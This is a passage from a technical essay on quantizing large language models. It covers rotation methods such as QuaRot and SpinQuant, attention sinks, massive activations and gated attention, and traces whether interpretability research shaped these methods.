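The condition on $H$ is close to requiring that the activations have no privileged basis in the statistical sense. A channel with very large activations gives $H$ an eigenvector almost exactly along that channel's axis. Four months after Elhage and colleagues asked why large features line up with the axes, Chee and colleagues showed why this alignment is bad for rounding. They don't cite the earlier study or any other interpretability paper. They took the idea of incoherence from work on matrix problems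 such as matrix completion, where the task is to fill in a large table from a few known cells. This can't be done if the information is concentrated in a few cells, so theorists assume that it is spread out. Chee and colleagues cite two papers for this assumption, including one from 2015 co-written by Christopher De Sa, who is also a co-author of *QuIP*.

To make the matrices incoherent, Chee and colleagues draw two random orthogonal matrices $U$ and $V$, replace $W$ with $UWV^{\top}$ and $H$ with $VHV^{\top}$, and round the transformed weights. The substitution leaves the error formula unchanged. When the model runs, it multiplies the activations by $V$ before each weight matrix and the output by $U^{\top}$. These extra steps raised the time per token on OPT-66B from 53 to 81 milliseconds, even though Chee and colleagues had built $U$ and $V$ from smaller matrices to speed up the multiplication.

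The 30-billion-parameter OPT model had a perplexity of 9.6 at 16 bits. Rounding each weight to the nearest grid point at 2 bits raised the perplexity to 41,548, and incoherence processing reduced that to 12.0. When the rounding included GPTQ's corrections, incoherence processing reduced the perplexity from 71.7 to 11.5.

Rotation isn't the only cause of these results, because the processing also rescales the channels and chooses the grid's range differently. Chee and colleagues tested the steps separately and together on a much smaller model, OPT-350M, at 3 bits. Rescaling alone gave an average perplexity of 32.6, and rotation alone gave 42.3. Using both gave 31.3, so rotation added little to rescaling on that model. Adding the new range lowered perplexity to 26.4.

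*QuIP#* (Tseng, Chee and colleagues, February 2024) replaced the random matrices with Hadamard matrices and random sign flips. For a vector of $n$ entries, this reduces the work from about $n\sqrt n$ operations to about $n\log n$ and gives a better guarantee on $\mu$. This change alone lowered the perplexity of Llama 2 70B at 2 bits from 5.90 to 4.58, compared with 3.12 at 16 bits.

Tseng and colleagues then expected the rotated weights to form a roughly round cloud, because a sum of many small independent contributions tends towards a bell curve. They designed grid points for eight weights at a time to cover such a cloud. This brought the perplexity to 4.16, and further training brought it to 3.91. Elhage and colleagues had used a similar argument to predict a kurtosis of 3. In this case the argument came from signal compression, and the survey-like *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026)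 places these methods within the classical theory of that field. According to the same paper, the bell curve is a modelling assumption used to design the grid points, not a theorem about real weights.

### SliceGPT and QuaRot

QuIP and QuIP# rotate the activations before each weight matrix and rotate the output back afterwards, so the outliers remain between the matrices. Quantizing the activations with little extra computation requires leaving the whole residual stream rotated. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues published the theorem that makes this possible in *SliceGPT* in January 2024. They call the property "computational invariance" and present it as a new insight.

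SliceGPT uses rotation to shrink a model rather than to quantize it. It rotates the residual stream so that the axes follow the directions in which the activations vary most, then deletes the coordinates that vary least. Llama 2 70B kept 96% of its benchmark performance after a quarter of the stream's width was cut. This rotation would be wrong for quantization because it concentrates the variation in a few coordinates instead of spreading it out.

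The insight was not new. Elhage and colleagues had stated the same property ten months earlier and had confirmed it by rotating a trained model. SliceGPT added a formal proof and a way to apply the idea to existing models that use LayerNorm. Subtracting the mean from a vector of $d$ coordinates is the same as multiplying it by a fixed matrix,

$$M=I-\frac1d\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. An engineer can fold $M$ into the weights that write to the stream, and the gains into the weights that read from it, which leaves plain RMSNorm. Elhage and colleagues had avoided the problem by training a model with a different normalization. The SliceGPT reference list includes neither their study nor *QuIP*. Since the proof takes only a few lines of linear algebra, an independent rediscovery is quite plausible.

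Four of the five people who wrote *SliceGPT* later worked on QuaRot with others, including Dan Alistarh, a co-author of *GPTQ*. *QuaRot* credits QuIP for incoherence, QuIP# for the randomized Hadamard matrix, and SliceGPT for the theorem that lets the weights absorb that matrix. The team knew about outlier features from the quantization papers on LLM.int8(), SmoothQuant and Outlier Suppression.

Some outliers occur inside the layers, where a nonlinear function prevents the stream's rotation from reaching them. QuaRot therefore applies a second Hadamard matrix while the model runs, just before the last matrix of each feed-forward block, and folds the inverse into that last matrix. Because of the Hadamard matrix's doubling structure, applying it to a vector of 4,096 entries takes only about 49,000 additions and subtractions, compared with nearly 17 million multiplications for an arbitrary matrix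 of the same size. QuaRot also applies the same rotation to the keys and queries, the vectors that attention compares. This leaves every comparison unchanged and lets the model store the keys of earlier tokens in 4 bits.

The table shows the perplexity of LLaMA-2 7B with 4-bit weights and activations. OmniQuant learns its scaling factors, and QUIK keeps outlier channels in higher precision, much as LLM.int8() does.

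| Method | Rounding of weights | Outlier channels kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unquantized | None | None | 5.47 |
| SmoothQuant | Nearest | 0 | 83.12 |
| OmniQuant | Nearest | 0 | 14.26 |
| QUIK | GPTQ | 256 | 8.87 |
| QuaRot | Nearest | 0 | 8.37 |
| QuaRot | GPTQ | 0 | 6.10 |

The usual comparison, 83.12 for SmoothQuant against 6.10 for rotation, slightly overstates rotation's advantage. Xiao and colleagues designed SmoothQuant for 8 bits, and the rotation result uses GPTQ while the SmoothQuant result uses nearest rounding. With nearest rounding for both, the gap is still 83.12 against 8.37, so GPTQ accounts for only a small part of it.

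At 8 bits, QuaRot with nearest rounding reached 5.50 without any sample text. LLM.int8() has to find the outlier channels and SmoothQuant has to measure the maximum of every channel, but QuaRot treats all channels alike, so it needs neither measurement. To come up with QuaRot, an engineer would only have to know that some coordinates are much larger than others, not that they are the same ones for every token.

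### SpinQuant

SpinQuant rotates the stream in the same way and also uses Hadamard matrices inside the layers. It adds a search for a good rotation. Liu and colleagues quantized LLaMA-2 7B to W4A4 after each of 100 random rotations and found that the best beat the worst by 13 percentage points of average accuracy. The spread was about 6 points among random Hadamard matrices. All these rotations leave the unquantized model's output unchanged, so an engineer can pick whichever quantizes best.

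They therefore trained the rotation. They started from a random Hadamard matrix and adjusted it for 100 steps on 800 text samples to reduce the quantized model's loss, using an optimizer that keeps the matrix orthogonal. The model's own weights stayed fixed. The next table shows LLaMA-2 7B's average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks, both unquantized and at W4A4 with nearest rounding.

| Rotation | Accuracy (%) |
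|---|---|
| None | 35.6 |
| Random orthogonal | 49.4 |
| Random Hadamard | 59.0 |
| Learned | 61.8 |
| Unquantized model | 66.9 |

The three steps have different origins. Either Elhage and colleagues' work or *QuIP* could have suggested the first, which added 13.8 points. The second, which added 9.6, came from QuIP#. The third, learning the rotation, was new in SpinQuant and added 2.8. On Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3 8B, learning the rotation added about 2 points over random Hadamard matrices.

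Liu and colleagues also report a gain of 16.2 points on Mistral 7B, but this number is doubtful because of what looks like a copying error. The two baseline scores for that model, with random Hadamard matrices in all four places, are identical to the scores listed for learned rotations in only two places.

SpinQuant's learned rotations also beat QuaRot. On Llama 3 8B with weights, activations and stored keys and values all in 4 bits, SpinQuant scored 65.5% and QuaRot 63.3%, both using GPTQ. The unquantized model scored 69.6%.

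To explain why rotation works, Liu and colleagues plotted the kurtosis of the activations, which Elhage and colleagues had used in 2023 to detect a privileged basis. Kurtosis was above 200 in many layers of LLaMA-2 7B before a random rotation and close to 3 in all layers afterward. Elhage and colleagues had made the same before-and-after comparison, but Liu and colleagues used a public model and also measured quantization error, which fell too.

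But a kurtosis of 3 is a better target for interpretability than for quantization, which benefits from even lower values. Values spread evenly over a range have a kurtosis of 1.8, and values of equal magnitude, half positive and half negative, have a kurtosis of 1. *OptRot* (Gadhikar, Grazzi and Hensman, 2025) searches for rotations that minimize the sum of the fourth powers of the weights. Because a rotation doesn't change the sum of the squares, this amounts to minimizing kurtosis when the mean is near zero. The paper derived this objective from QuIP's error bound by replacing the largest weight with a smoother quantity, and noted the relation to kurtosis afterwards. Its rotations did better than SpinQuant's when only the weights were quantized but worse at W4A4.

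SpinQuant reached products in October 2024. Meta's *Introducing quantized Llama models with increased speed and a reduced memory footprint* (2024) announced versions of Llama 3.2 1B and 3B for phones, with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations in most layers. Meta released each model in two forms. It made one with SpinQuant, and the other by training the model further with simulated rounding and then adding small trainable matrices in 16 bits. Meta found the second more accurate, but offered SpinQuant because developers can apply it to their own fine-tuned models without access to the training data.

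Rotation helps less at these bit widths than at W4A4. In tests by Liu and colleagues with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, average accuracy rose from 55.4% with plain rounding to 56.5% with SpinQuant on the 1B model, and from 58.6% to 63.2% on the 3B model. Rotation probably helped the released models less than it did in those tests, because the released models have a separate scale for every 32 weights and so already suffer less from outliers.

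### Who cited whom

The table lists the papers in the order they appeared. In December 2021, more than a year before the first of them, "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" stated that the residual stream has no privileged basis.

| Date | Work | Contribution | Interpretability research cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Elhage and colleagues | Rotated a trained model and measured kurtosis | Is itself interpretability |
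| July 2023 | QuIP, Chee and colleagues | Random rotation of weights | None |
| January 2024 | SliceGPT, Ashkboos and colleagues | Rotation absorbed into the weights | None |
| February 2024 | QuIP#, Tseng and colleagues | Hadamard matrices | None in the main text |
| Spring 2024 | QuaRot, Ashkboos and colleagues | Rotation of activations, keys and values | None |
| May 2024 | SpinQuant, Liu and colleagues | Learned rotation | The study of March 2023 |

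Liu and colleagues write "inspired by", a stronger acknowledgement than most citations, and specify what they took. They credit Elhage and colleagues' 2023 study, together with SliceGPT, for showing that a transformer's output doesn't depend on how its residual stream is rotated. They cite the 2023 study again for observing that a random rotation blends large and small values into a distribution with fewer outliers. They use nothing from its main investigation, which was about why the outliers sit on the axes, and SpinQuant would work just as well if the Adam optimizer weren't part of the explanation.

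Both borrowed ideas were also available elsewhere by May 2024. *SliceGPT* contained the first, with a proof, and *QuIP* contained the second for weights. The team also already knew about outliers, since Tijmen Blankevoort, who worked on *SpinQuant*, had co-written Qualcomm's 2021 study of outliers in BERT. The acknowledgement may also have been written later than the method. The published text is a revision, because it includes results for Llama 3.2, which Meta released in September 2024, and researchers sometimes credit earlier work after a reviewer or colleague points it out. There is no particular sign that this happened here.

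The missing citations are weaker evidence still, because people pick up ideas from talks, blog posts and conversations and may forget where they first heard them. By 2024 anyone who followed interpretability would have come across the claim that the residual stream has no special axes, and someone on the QuaRot or SliceGPT teams may well have too. A reference list can't rule this out, but it can show whether a paper's argument depends on a source. QuaRot's argument doesn't depend on the interpretability claim, because every ingredient has a documented origin in work on compression.

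### Whether rotation would have arrived anyway

QuaRot offers the closest thing to a natural experiment, because another team produced a 4-bit rotation method within about two months of it, and only that other team credited interpretability research. If Elhage and colleagues had never published, QuIP, QuIP#, SliceGPT and QuaRot would most likely have appeared much as they did. Learned rotations might have come later, though more likely by a few months than by years. Anyone testing QuaRot with several random seeds would have noticed that some rotations work better than others, and methods for optimizing orthogonal matrices were already available.

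The two methods are not fully independent, since both build on SliceGPT. If SliceGPT drew on interpretability research without acknowledging it, the natural experiment would be much weaker. But Hadamard matrices also appeared in other low-precision work. *QuaRot* mentions that Xi and colleagues used them in 2023 to train transformers with 4-bit integers, applying one at each linear layer. That method doesn't rely on rotating the whole stream, so it didn't need the invariance that SliceGPT and the 2023 study describe.

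Interpretability researchers did have the central idea first. In March 2023, Elhage and colleagues showed on one model that rotating the residual stream leaves the output practically unchanged and removes the outliers from the activations. QuaRot depends on both facts. Elhage and colleagues considered numerical precision only as a possible cause of the outliers, and they proposed no quantization method. Someone who read their study alongside *SmoothQuant* could have tried 4-bit activations that spring, but apparently nobody did. A year later, the QuaRot team developed the method from other sources.

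## Whether knowing what outliers do yields better quantization

Mixed-precision decomposition, smoothing and rotation work regardless of what the outliers do inside the model. If mechanistic analysis matters for quantization, a method based on an explanation of what they do should beat methods that ignore it, or at least work where those fail. The first such method came from Qualcomm, whose 2021 study of BERT had included a hypothesis about inactive attention heads. *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) developed that hypothesis into a full explanation and redesigned attention to match.

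### How an attention head does nothing

An attention layer contains several heads, each with its own weight matrices. For each token, a head gives every visible token $j$ a score $z_j$, the logit. It converts the logits into attention weights $p_j$ with softmax, and adds up the tokens' value vectors $v_j$ in those proportions:

$$p_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_j p_j v_j$$

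Sometimes an attention head has nothing useful to add. Softmax weights are always positive and add up to 1, so the head can't set them all to zero. But it can put nearly all the weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. Its output is then close to zero, so it leaves the residual stream almost unchanged.

Bondarenko and colleagues saw this pattern in BERT. More than 97% of the outliers in two late layers occurred at separators, full stops and commas. The dimension with the most outliers belonged to a head that gave almost all of its attention to these tokens, whose value vectors were small. A vision transformer used background patches in much the same way.

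Large activations arise because softmax needs large gaps between logits to concentrate weight on one token. In a passage of 128 tokens, a token gets 99% of the weight only if its logit exceeds the other 127 by about 9.4. For 99.9% the gap is about 11.7, and for 100% it would be infinite. The head computes its logits from the normalized stream, where all vectors have about the same length, so a token can reach such a gap only if a few of its coordinates are much larger than the rest. According to Bondarenko and colleagues, that is why the feed-forward block of the previous layer produces such large values. Because softmax never outputs exactly zero, the gradient always pushes the gap slightly wider, and the outliers keep growing as training continues.

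The observations in BERT fit this account but do not prove it, because heads might attend to separators for some other reason. A better test is to give the heads another way to produce zero and see whether the outliers disappear.

### Clipped softmax and gated attention

Bondarenko and colleagues tried two ways. Clipped softmax stretches the attention weights slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and cuts off whatever falls outside it:

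$$p'_j=\mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,p_j+\gamma,\;0,\;1\big),\qquad \gamma\le 0,\quad \zeta\ge 1$$

With $\zeta=1$ and $\gamma=-0.03$, every weight below about 2.9% becomes exactly zero. An equal share of attention in a 128-token passage is 0.8%, so a head can output zero by spreading its attention evenly, without large logits. With $\gamma=-0.003$, the cutoff is 0.3%, below an equal share, so spreading attention evenly does not produce zero. Consistent with this, the largest activation in BERT was 735 with ordinary softmax, 688 with $\gamma=-0.003$ and 20 with $\gamma=-0.03$. Raising $\zeta$ above 1, which allows weights of exactly 1, made little difference.

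Gated attention multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1:

$$\text{output}'=\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(G(x)\big)\cdot\sum_j p_j v_j$$

$G$ is a small function of the token's vector $x$, learned with the rest of the model. When the gate is near zero, the head outputs almost nothing for that token, whichever tokens it attends to. For BERT-base, the gates add less than 0.009% to the model's size.

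The researchers trained language models from scratch with each kind of attention, then quantized weights and activations to 8 bits, with activation ranges fixed in advance.

| Model | Attention | Perplexity before quantization | Largest activation | Perplexity at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Ordinary | 4.49 | 735 | 1,294 |
| BERT-base | Clipped softmax | 4.39 | 21.5 | 4.52 |
| BERT-base | Gated | 4.45 | 39.2 | 4.65 |
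| OPT-125M | Ordinary | 15.84 | 340 | 21.18 |
| OPT-125M | Clipped softmax | 16.29 | 63.2 | 37.20 |
| OPT-125M | Gated | 15.55 | 8.7 | 16.02 |
| OPT-350M | Ordinary | 13.19 | 253 | 37.52 |
| OPT-350M | Gated | 13.01 | 65.4 | 14.42 |
| OPT-1.3B | Ordinary | 12.13 | 428 | 989.6 |
| OPT-1.3B | Gated | 12.21 | 67.2 | 29.95 |

The BERT results support the explanation. Vision transformers gave a similar result. Either change raised their 8-bit accuracy from 69.2% to about 79.8%, compared with 80.8% for the unquantized original. But clipped softmax made OPT harder to quantize, and Bondarenko and colleagues had no explanation for this. One possible reason is that each position in OPT can attend only to the tokens up to that point, so the number of visible tokens varies and no single cutoff suits every position.

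In the last row of the table, gating greatly improved the 1.3-billion-parameter model, but its perplexity of 30 is still far too high to be useful. Smoothing does much better on OPT models and needs no retraining. Son, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Prefixing Attention Sinks can Mitigate Activation Outliers for Large Language Model Quantization*, smoothed OPT-6.7B and measured a perplexity of 10.85 at 8 bits, compared with 10.86 at 16 bits. The comparison between gating and smoothing is rough because the Qualcomm team had trained its OPT models only briefly. Even so, the explanation of what outliers do had led to a convincing experiment but no practical advantage over smoothing at 8 bits.

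### Massive activations as constants

The token that absorbs the attention contributes almost nothing in the Qualcomm account. Sun and colleagues gave these tokens a more positive role in their 2024 study of massive activations. They changed LLaMA2-7B's four massive activations in the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero cut average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%, while replacing them with their averages over 100 other passages left it at 68.94%. So the model needs these values, but they carry no information about the passage and act like a bias term, the constant $b$ in $Wx+b$.

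The constant reaches other tokens through attention. Normalization turns a token with massive activations into nearly the same vector every time, and so its value vector $v_j$ hardly changes either. Let $C$ be the set of tokens with massive activations. The output of a head then splits into two parts:

$$\sum_j p_jv_j=\sum_{j\in C}p_jv_j+\sum_{j\notin C}p_jv_j$$

Sun and colleagues found that the first part is nearly constant across tokens. They think the model stores this constant at the first token because every later token can attend to it, and at punctuation because little meaning is lost there.

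If that is right, a model with an explicit constant should not need massive activations. The team gave each head of a GPT-2 model an extra key $k'$ and value $v'$, which are learned parameters and belong to no token:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^{\top}\;\;k']}{\sqrt d}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ v'^{\top}\end{bmatrix}$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of the tokens, and $d$ is their dimension. The model performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2 and had no massive activations. A third GPT-2, with an extra token at the start of every passage instead, still developed massive activations.

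This doesn't really conflict with the Qualcomm account. The weight a head gives to $k'$ depends on the query, so if $v'$ is small, the extra pair can also turn the head nearly off for some queries. The two accounts differ over whether the constant itself matters or only the attention it takes away from other tokens.

### Sinks in a prefix

A constant can be computed once and reused, and CushionCache, the prefix method of Son and colleagues, takes advantage of this. It places a few artificial tokens in front of every text to serve as attention sinks, so that no real token has to become one. The model uses only these tokens' keys and values, which an engineer can compute in advance and store, so the quantizer never has to handle their activations.

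To find a prefix, Son and colleagues start with a sample text of 512 tokens. They try every token in the vocabulary and keep the one that most reduces the rounding error of the text that follows. They continue adding tokens as long as each new one at least halves the error. They then fine-tune the stored keys and values, but not the model's weights, to reduce both rounding error and prediction error. The table shows perplexity with 8-bit weights and activations, without and with the prefix. At 16 bits, perplexity is 5.47 for LLaMA2-7B and 6.13 for LLaMA3-8B.

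| Activation scale | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One per tensor, fixed in advance | 9,250 → 5.98 | 9,759 → 7.41 |
| The same, with smoothing | 15,440 → 5.87 | 14,023 → 7.37 |
| One per tensor, computed at run time | 8.01 → 5.69 | 23.86 → 7.30 |
| One per token, computed at run time | 5.47 → 5.37 | 6.22 → 6.15 |

In the first two rows, methods that don't address the cause of the outliers fail completely, and adding the prefix fixes them. A scale fixed in advance is the fastest kind, because the processor doesn't have to find the maximum while the model runs, and processors that share a large model don't have to synchronize it. In the last row, the prefix had little left to improve. The prefix even brings LLaMA2-7B below its 16-bit perplexity, which quantization can't explain, so part of the gain must come from the fine-tuning on text.

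The prefix is therefore valuable for one kind of hardware-friendly quantization but nearly unnecessary when each token has its own scale. This is expected if the prefix works by remedying massive activations, since with separate scales they degrade the quantization of only their own token.

Son and colleagues say they were inspired by the 2023 Qualcomm explanation, which built on the 2019 interpretability studies of BERT's attention to separators. But their search measures only rounding error. Someone who had noticed that the trouble always starts at the first token could have tried putting a dummy token there without knowing what a sink is for.

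Engineers also quantize the cache, where a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, so that longer texts fit into memory. *IntactKV* (2024) and *KVSink* (2025) leave the sink tokens' entries unquantized, which takes almost no extra memory. If 4 tokens out of 4,096 stay in 16 bits and the rest are stored in 4, the average is 4.01 bits. These methods require identifying the sink tokens, but again they would work whatever the sinks did.

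### The tokens that random rotations damage

Knowing about massive activations also let researchers explain why Hadamard matrices work much better than random orthogonal ones for rotation at 4 bits. *QuaRot* and *SpinQuant* had both reported this gap without explaining its size. *DFRot* (Xiang and Zhang, 2024) compared the rounding errors token by token and found almost no difference except in the few tokens with massive activations. Xiang and Zhang then kept those tokens, often fewer than one in a thousand, in 16 bits and quantized everything else as before. The table shows perplexity with 4-bit weights and activations.

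| Model | Random | Hadamard | Random, exempting massive tokens | Hadamard, exempting massive tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 6.62 | 6.33 | 6.27 | 6.28 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 7.71 | 6.20 | 6.10 | 6.10 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 5.92 | 5.46 | 5.34 | 5.37 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 10.15 | 8.02 | 7.68 | 7.67 |

The gap disappears, and some arithmetic on LLaMA2-7B suggests why. The two massive values at its first token average about 2,557 and −1,507. After normalization, the vector is roughly 55 in one coordinate, −33 in another and close to zero elsewhere. A 4-bit grid represents this vector well without rotation because only two values are large. A Hadamard matrix turns the vector into 4,096 numbers of just two magnitudes, about 1.37 and 0.35, and the typical rounding error is about 0.03. A random rotation produces values that follow a bell curve, the largest of them nearly 4, and the typical error is about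 0.15. The whole model depends on this token, and a random rotation makes its rounding error worse.

Xiang and Zhang used the finding to choose better rotations. They look for the matrix $R$ that minimizes the rounding error of the rotated vectors, but give the massive tokens a much larger weight $\beta^2$:

$$\min_R\;\sum_{x\ \text{ordinary}}\lVert xR-\mathcal Q(xR)\rVert^2+\beta^2\sum_{x\ \text{massive}}\lVert xR-\mathcal Q(xR)\rVert^2$$

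$\mathcal Q$ is rounding to the grid. The procedure alternates between rounding the rotated vectors and solving exactly for the rotation that brings the original vectors closest to the rounded ones. Values of $\beta$ between 50 and 200 worked well. With $\beta=1$, LLaMA2-13B did worse than with a plain Hadamard matrix because the procedure then favored the ordinary tokens over the massive ones.

DFRot lowered the perplexity of LLaMA3-70B from QuaRot's 5.92 to 4.97 and that of LLaMA3-8B from 8.11 to 7.78, but it was slightly worse than QuaRot on LLaMA2-70B and two of the original LLaMA models. On LLaMA3-8B, SpinQuant reached a perplexity of 7.28, and a later method, OSTQuant, reached 7.24. Both learn their transformations by training, without singling out massive tokens, and OSTQuant beat DFRot on all eight models. DFRot needs much less computation, using one text sample and taking about eight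 minutes on one processor for a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Its diagnosis that a few tokens matter more is more impressive than its performance, because training based on how rounding errors affect the model's output can account for those tokens without identifying them in advance.

### Gated attention in Qwen models

The gate returned in much larger models, for different reasons. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) came mostly from the team behind Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. The researchers had been studying a design that uses gates to select among versions of an attention head, and noticed that much of the benefit remained when there was only one version to select. So they compared more than 30 ways of gating attention, in models with up to 15 billion parameters.

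The gate worked best at the output of each head, where the Qualcomm team had put it. The table shows five variants in the 15-billion-parameter model, with the largest activation averaged over layers.

| Gate | Attention on the first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| On each head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
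| On the output, same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| On the output, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

The last row is good evidence for the Qualcomm explanation, because a gate that can't fall below 0.5 can't turn a head off, and both the sink and the large activations remain. The third row suggests that a sink doesn't need massive activations, since the activations are small and the first token still gets 30% of the attention.

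Qiu and colleagues were interested in accuracy, stable training and scaling rather than quantization. They cite the 2023 Qualcomm paper as the work closest to theirs, but say it used gates mainly to remove outliers for quantization. The gate lowered perplexity more than adding parameters elsewhere did. It also nearly eliminated sudden jumps in the training loss and allowed higher learning rates, including one at which an ungated model diverged. When they extended a model's context to 128,000 tokens, it scored 58.8 on a long-text benchmark with the gate and 31.7 without. They mention numerical precision once, as a possible reason for the stability, since smaller activations may cause fewer rounding errors in 16-bit training.

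Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 both use gated attention. In Qwen3-Next, the largest activation in the residual stream is only 38.5. But in Qwen3.5, which replaces most attention layers with a more efficient kind, Su and colleagues found that smaller massive activations still build up just before each remaining full attention layer. In their own experiments, adding the gate to such a model greatly shrank these peaks but did not remove them.

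OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS instead has learned sinks, similar to the extra key of the 2024 study. Its real tokens show neither attention sinks nor massive activations. But both GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next still have outlier features. The gate therefore removes massive activations, which engineers could already handle with a separate scale for each token, and leaves outlier features, which are harder to handle.

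### Two accounts from 2026

Two papers from early 2026 propose more exact explanations of what the large values are for. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues (a different team from the 2024 one) describe massive activations as implicit parameters. The affected tokens have nearly constant vectors, which the heads can use as a fixed reference until a block near the end of the model cancels the massive activations with values of the opposite sign. The team regards attention sinks as a separate phenomenon, a learned form of gating that lets some heads concentrate on nearby words.

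The evidence comes from 7-billion-parameter models trained with one change at a time. Without a gate, the largest activation was 3,818, and 46% of heads, roughly speaking, had a sink. A gate on each head that depended on the token's current vector reduced these to 186 and 6.4%. A learned gate with the same setting for every token left them at 1,884 and 41.3%. Sinks therefore seem to serve a function that varies with the input, which a fixed setting can't do. Training only on predictions that had at least 1,024 tokens of context made sinks much rarer but raised the largest activation to more than 38,000, so removing sinks doesn't guarantee that a model will be easy to quantize.

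Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, propose that attention sinks and outlier features both serve to rescale other values. A large attention logit reduces the weight on the other tokens, and a large coordinate in the residual stream makes normalization shrink the other coordinates, because RMSNorm divides them all by their root mean square.

If all but one of a vector's 4,096 entries have magnitude 1 and the remaining entry is 64, the divisor is about 1.4 and the others shrink to 0.71. If the remaining entry is 128, they shrink to 0.45. The model can thus scale the other entries in a token's vector by changing one coordinate. The learned gains are consistent with this. In one of the team's models, the gain of the outlier channel was as low as 0.004, while most gains were near 1, so the outlier affects the divisor but is almost removed from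 the result.

Researchers agree that a gate can replace a sink, but disagree about whether a model without a gate needs large values. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model can lose either massive activations or sinks without harm, and that the two occur together because of incidental design choices. Qiu and colleagues call rescaling by outliers essential for training. When they capped the values in the residual stream of an ungated 2-billion-parameter model at 100, training diverged.

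Part of the disagreement is only apparent. Capping a value takes away something the model was using, whereas Sun and colleagues changed the model so that it worked differently from the start. But both teams ran one similar experiment and got contradictory results. Each replaced normalization with a function that squashes every coordinate separately, so that an outlier can't rescale anything. The 7-billion-parameter model of Sun and colleagues did as well as it had with normalization, with a perplexity of 10.0 instead of 10.1. The 2-billion-parameter model of Qiu and colleagues diverged at the usual learning rate. At the best rate they found, its loss was about 0.25 higher than with normalization, making its perplexity nearly 30% higher. The models and training recipes differed in many ways, so it is hard to say which result is typical.

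"Essential" seems too strong a word for outlier features in particular. When Qiu and colleagues capped the residual stream at 10 in a model with gated attention, the loss rose by only 0.003. They acknowledge that they don't know why training should need this rescaling.

### GatedNorm at 4 bits

The rescaling account does lead to a new method. If the model uses outliers to turn its vectors up and down, an explicit volume control should make them unnecessary. GatedNorm adds one after each normalization. It takes the normalized vector $y$, passes it through two small matrices and multiplies each coordinate by the result:

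$$y'=\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(W_{\text{up}}\,\mathrm{swish}(W_{\text{down}}\,y)\big)\odot y$$

Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The inner vector has only about 16 entries, so the extra computation is small, less than 3% in larger models. A second method, PreAffine, keeps the outliers but moves them into a learned factor applied just before normalization, so the values in the stream itself are less extreme.

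Qiu and colleagues trained three models of about 25 billion parameters, all with gated attention, and quantized them to a 4-bit floating-point format. The table gives average scores on eleven benchmarks.

| Model | 16 bits | W4A4 | W4A4 with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated attention only | 52.71 | 50.89 | 51.23 |
| With PreAffine | 52.99 | 49.84 | 50.23 |
| With GatedNorm | 54.79 | 53.43 | 53.56 |

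At 4 bits, the model with GatedNorm scores 2.5 points higher than the one without. It already led by 2.1 points at 16 bits, so most of the lead comes from a better model and only about 0.5 points from better quantization. The quantization benefit is larger on some tasks. On a multilingual mathematics test, quantizing to 4 bits lowered the score by 2.9 points with GatedNorm and by 7.4 without it.

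PreAffine halved the largest activation in the stream but made quantization worse. The large values reappeared inside the normalization step, whose output goes to the quantizer. The rescaling account predicts this, since PreAffine leaves the model dependent on outliers. A researcher who looked only at the largest value in the stream would have expected an improvement.

There is a similar case in which the explanation predicted where a new problem would arise. Some recent models use attention residuals, a design in which each layer receives a weighted mixture of the outputs of all earlier layers. A second softmax sets the weights, so these also have to add up to 1. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, reasoned that a layer with nothing to contribute would be in the same position as an idle attention head. In a small Llama model that they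 converted to this design, kurtosis rose from around 3 to more than 50 in every layer. Their remedy, OASIS, uses a modified softmax in both places:

$$\tilde p_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{1+\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The extra 1 in the denominator lets the weights add up to less than 1. OASIS also gives less weight to layers whose heads are mostly idle. Across three models, it reduced 8-bit perplexity by 82% on average and raised 4-bit scores on a mathematics benchmark by 42%, relative to unmodified attention residuals. Those percentages somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the baseline design had created much of the problem.

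### Explanations that came after the fixes

A sceptic can say that mechanistic analysis mostly explained problems that engineers had already solved. Smoothing made 8-bit activations practical by November 2022, seven months before the Qualcomm explanation appeared, and QuaRot reached 4 bits before Son and colleagues published their prefixes. The history of attention sinks looks similar. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 210 studies, dates the practical use of sinks from 2023, the study of their causes from 2024 and systematic attempts to remove them from 2025.

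The order of events matters less for gates than for the other methods, because a change to the architecture can only help models that have not yet been trained. Few laboratories will alter an expensive training run to make quantization easier when they can apply smoothing or rotation afterwards at almost no cost. The Qualcomm researchers had both the explanation and the gate in 2023, two years before the survey's date for such work, but they lacked evidence that the gate would also improve a large model at full precision. The Qwen team later supplied that evidence.

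That history also weakens the claim that the explanation was necessary. The Qwen team adopted the gate for its effect on accuracy, and gates had been common in neural networks since the 1990s. Large models with small activations would probably have arrived around 2025 even if nobody had worked out how an attention head does nothing. The prefixes and DFRot are different because they work on finished models and their designers started from findings about sinks and massive activations. But both methods depend mainly on the location of the troublesome tokens, which is descriptive knowledge.

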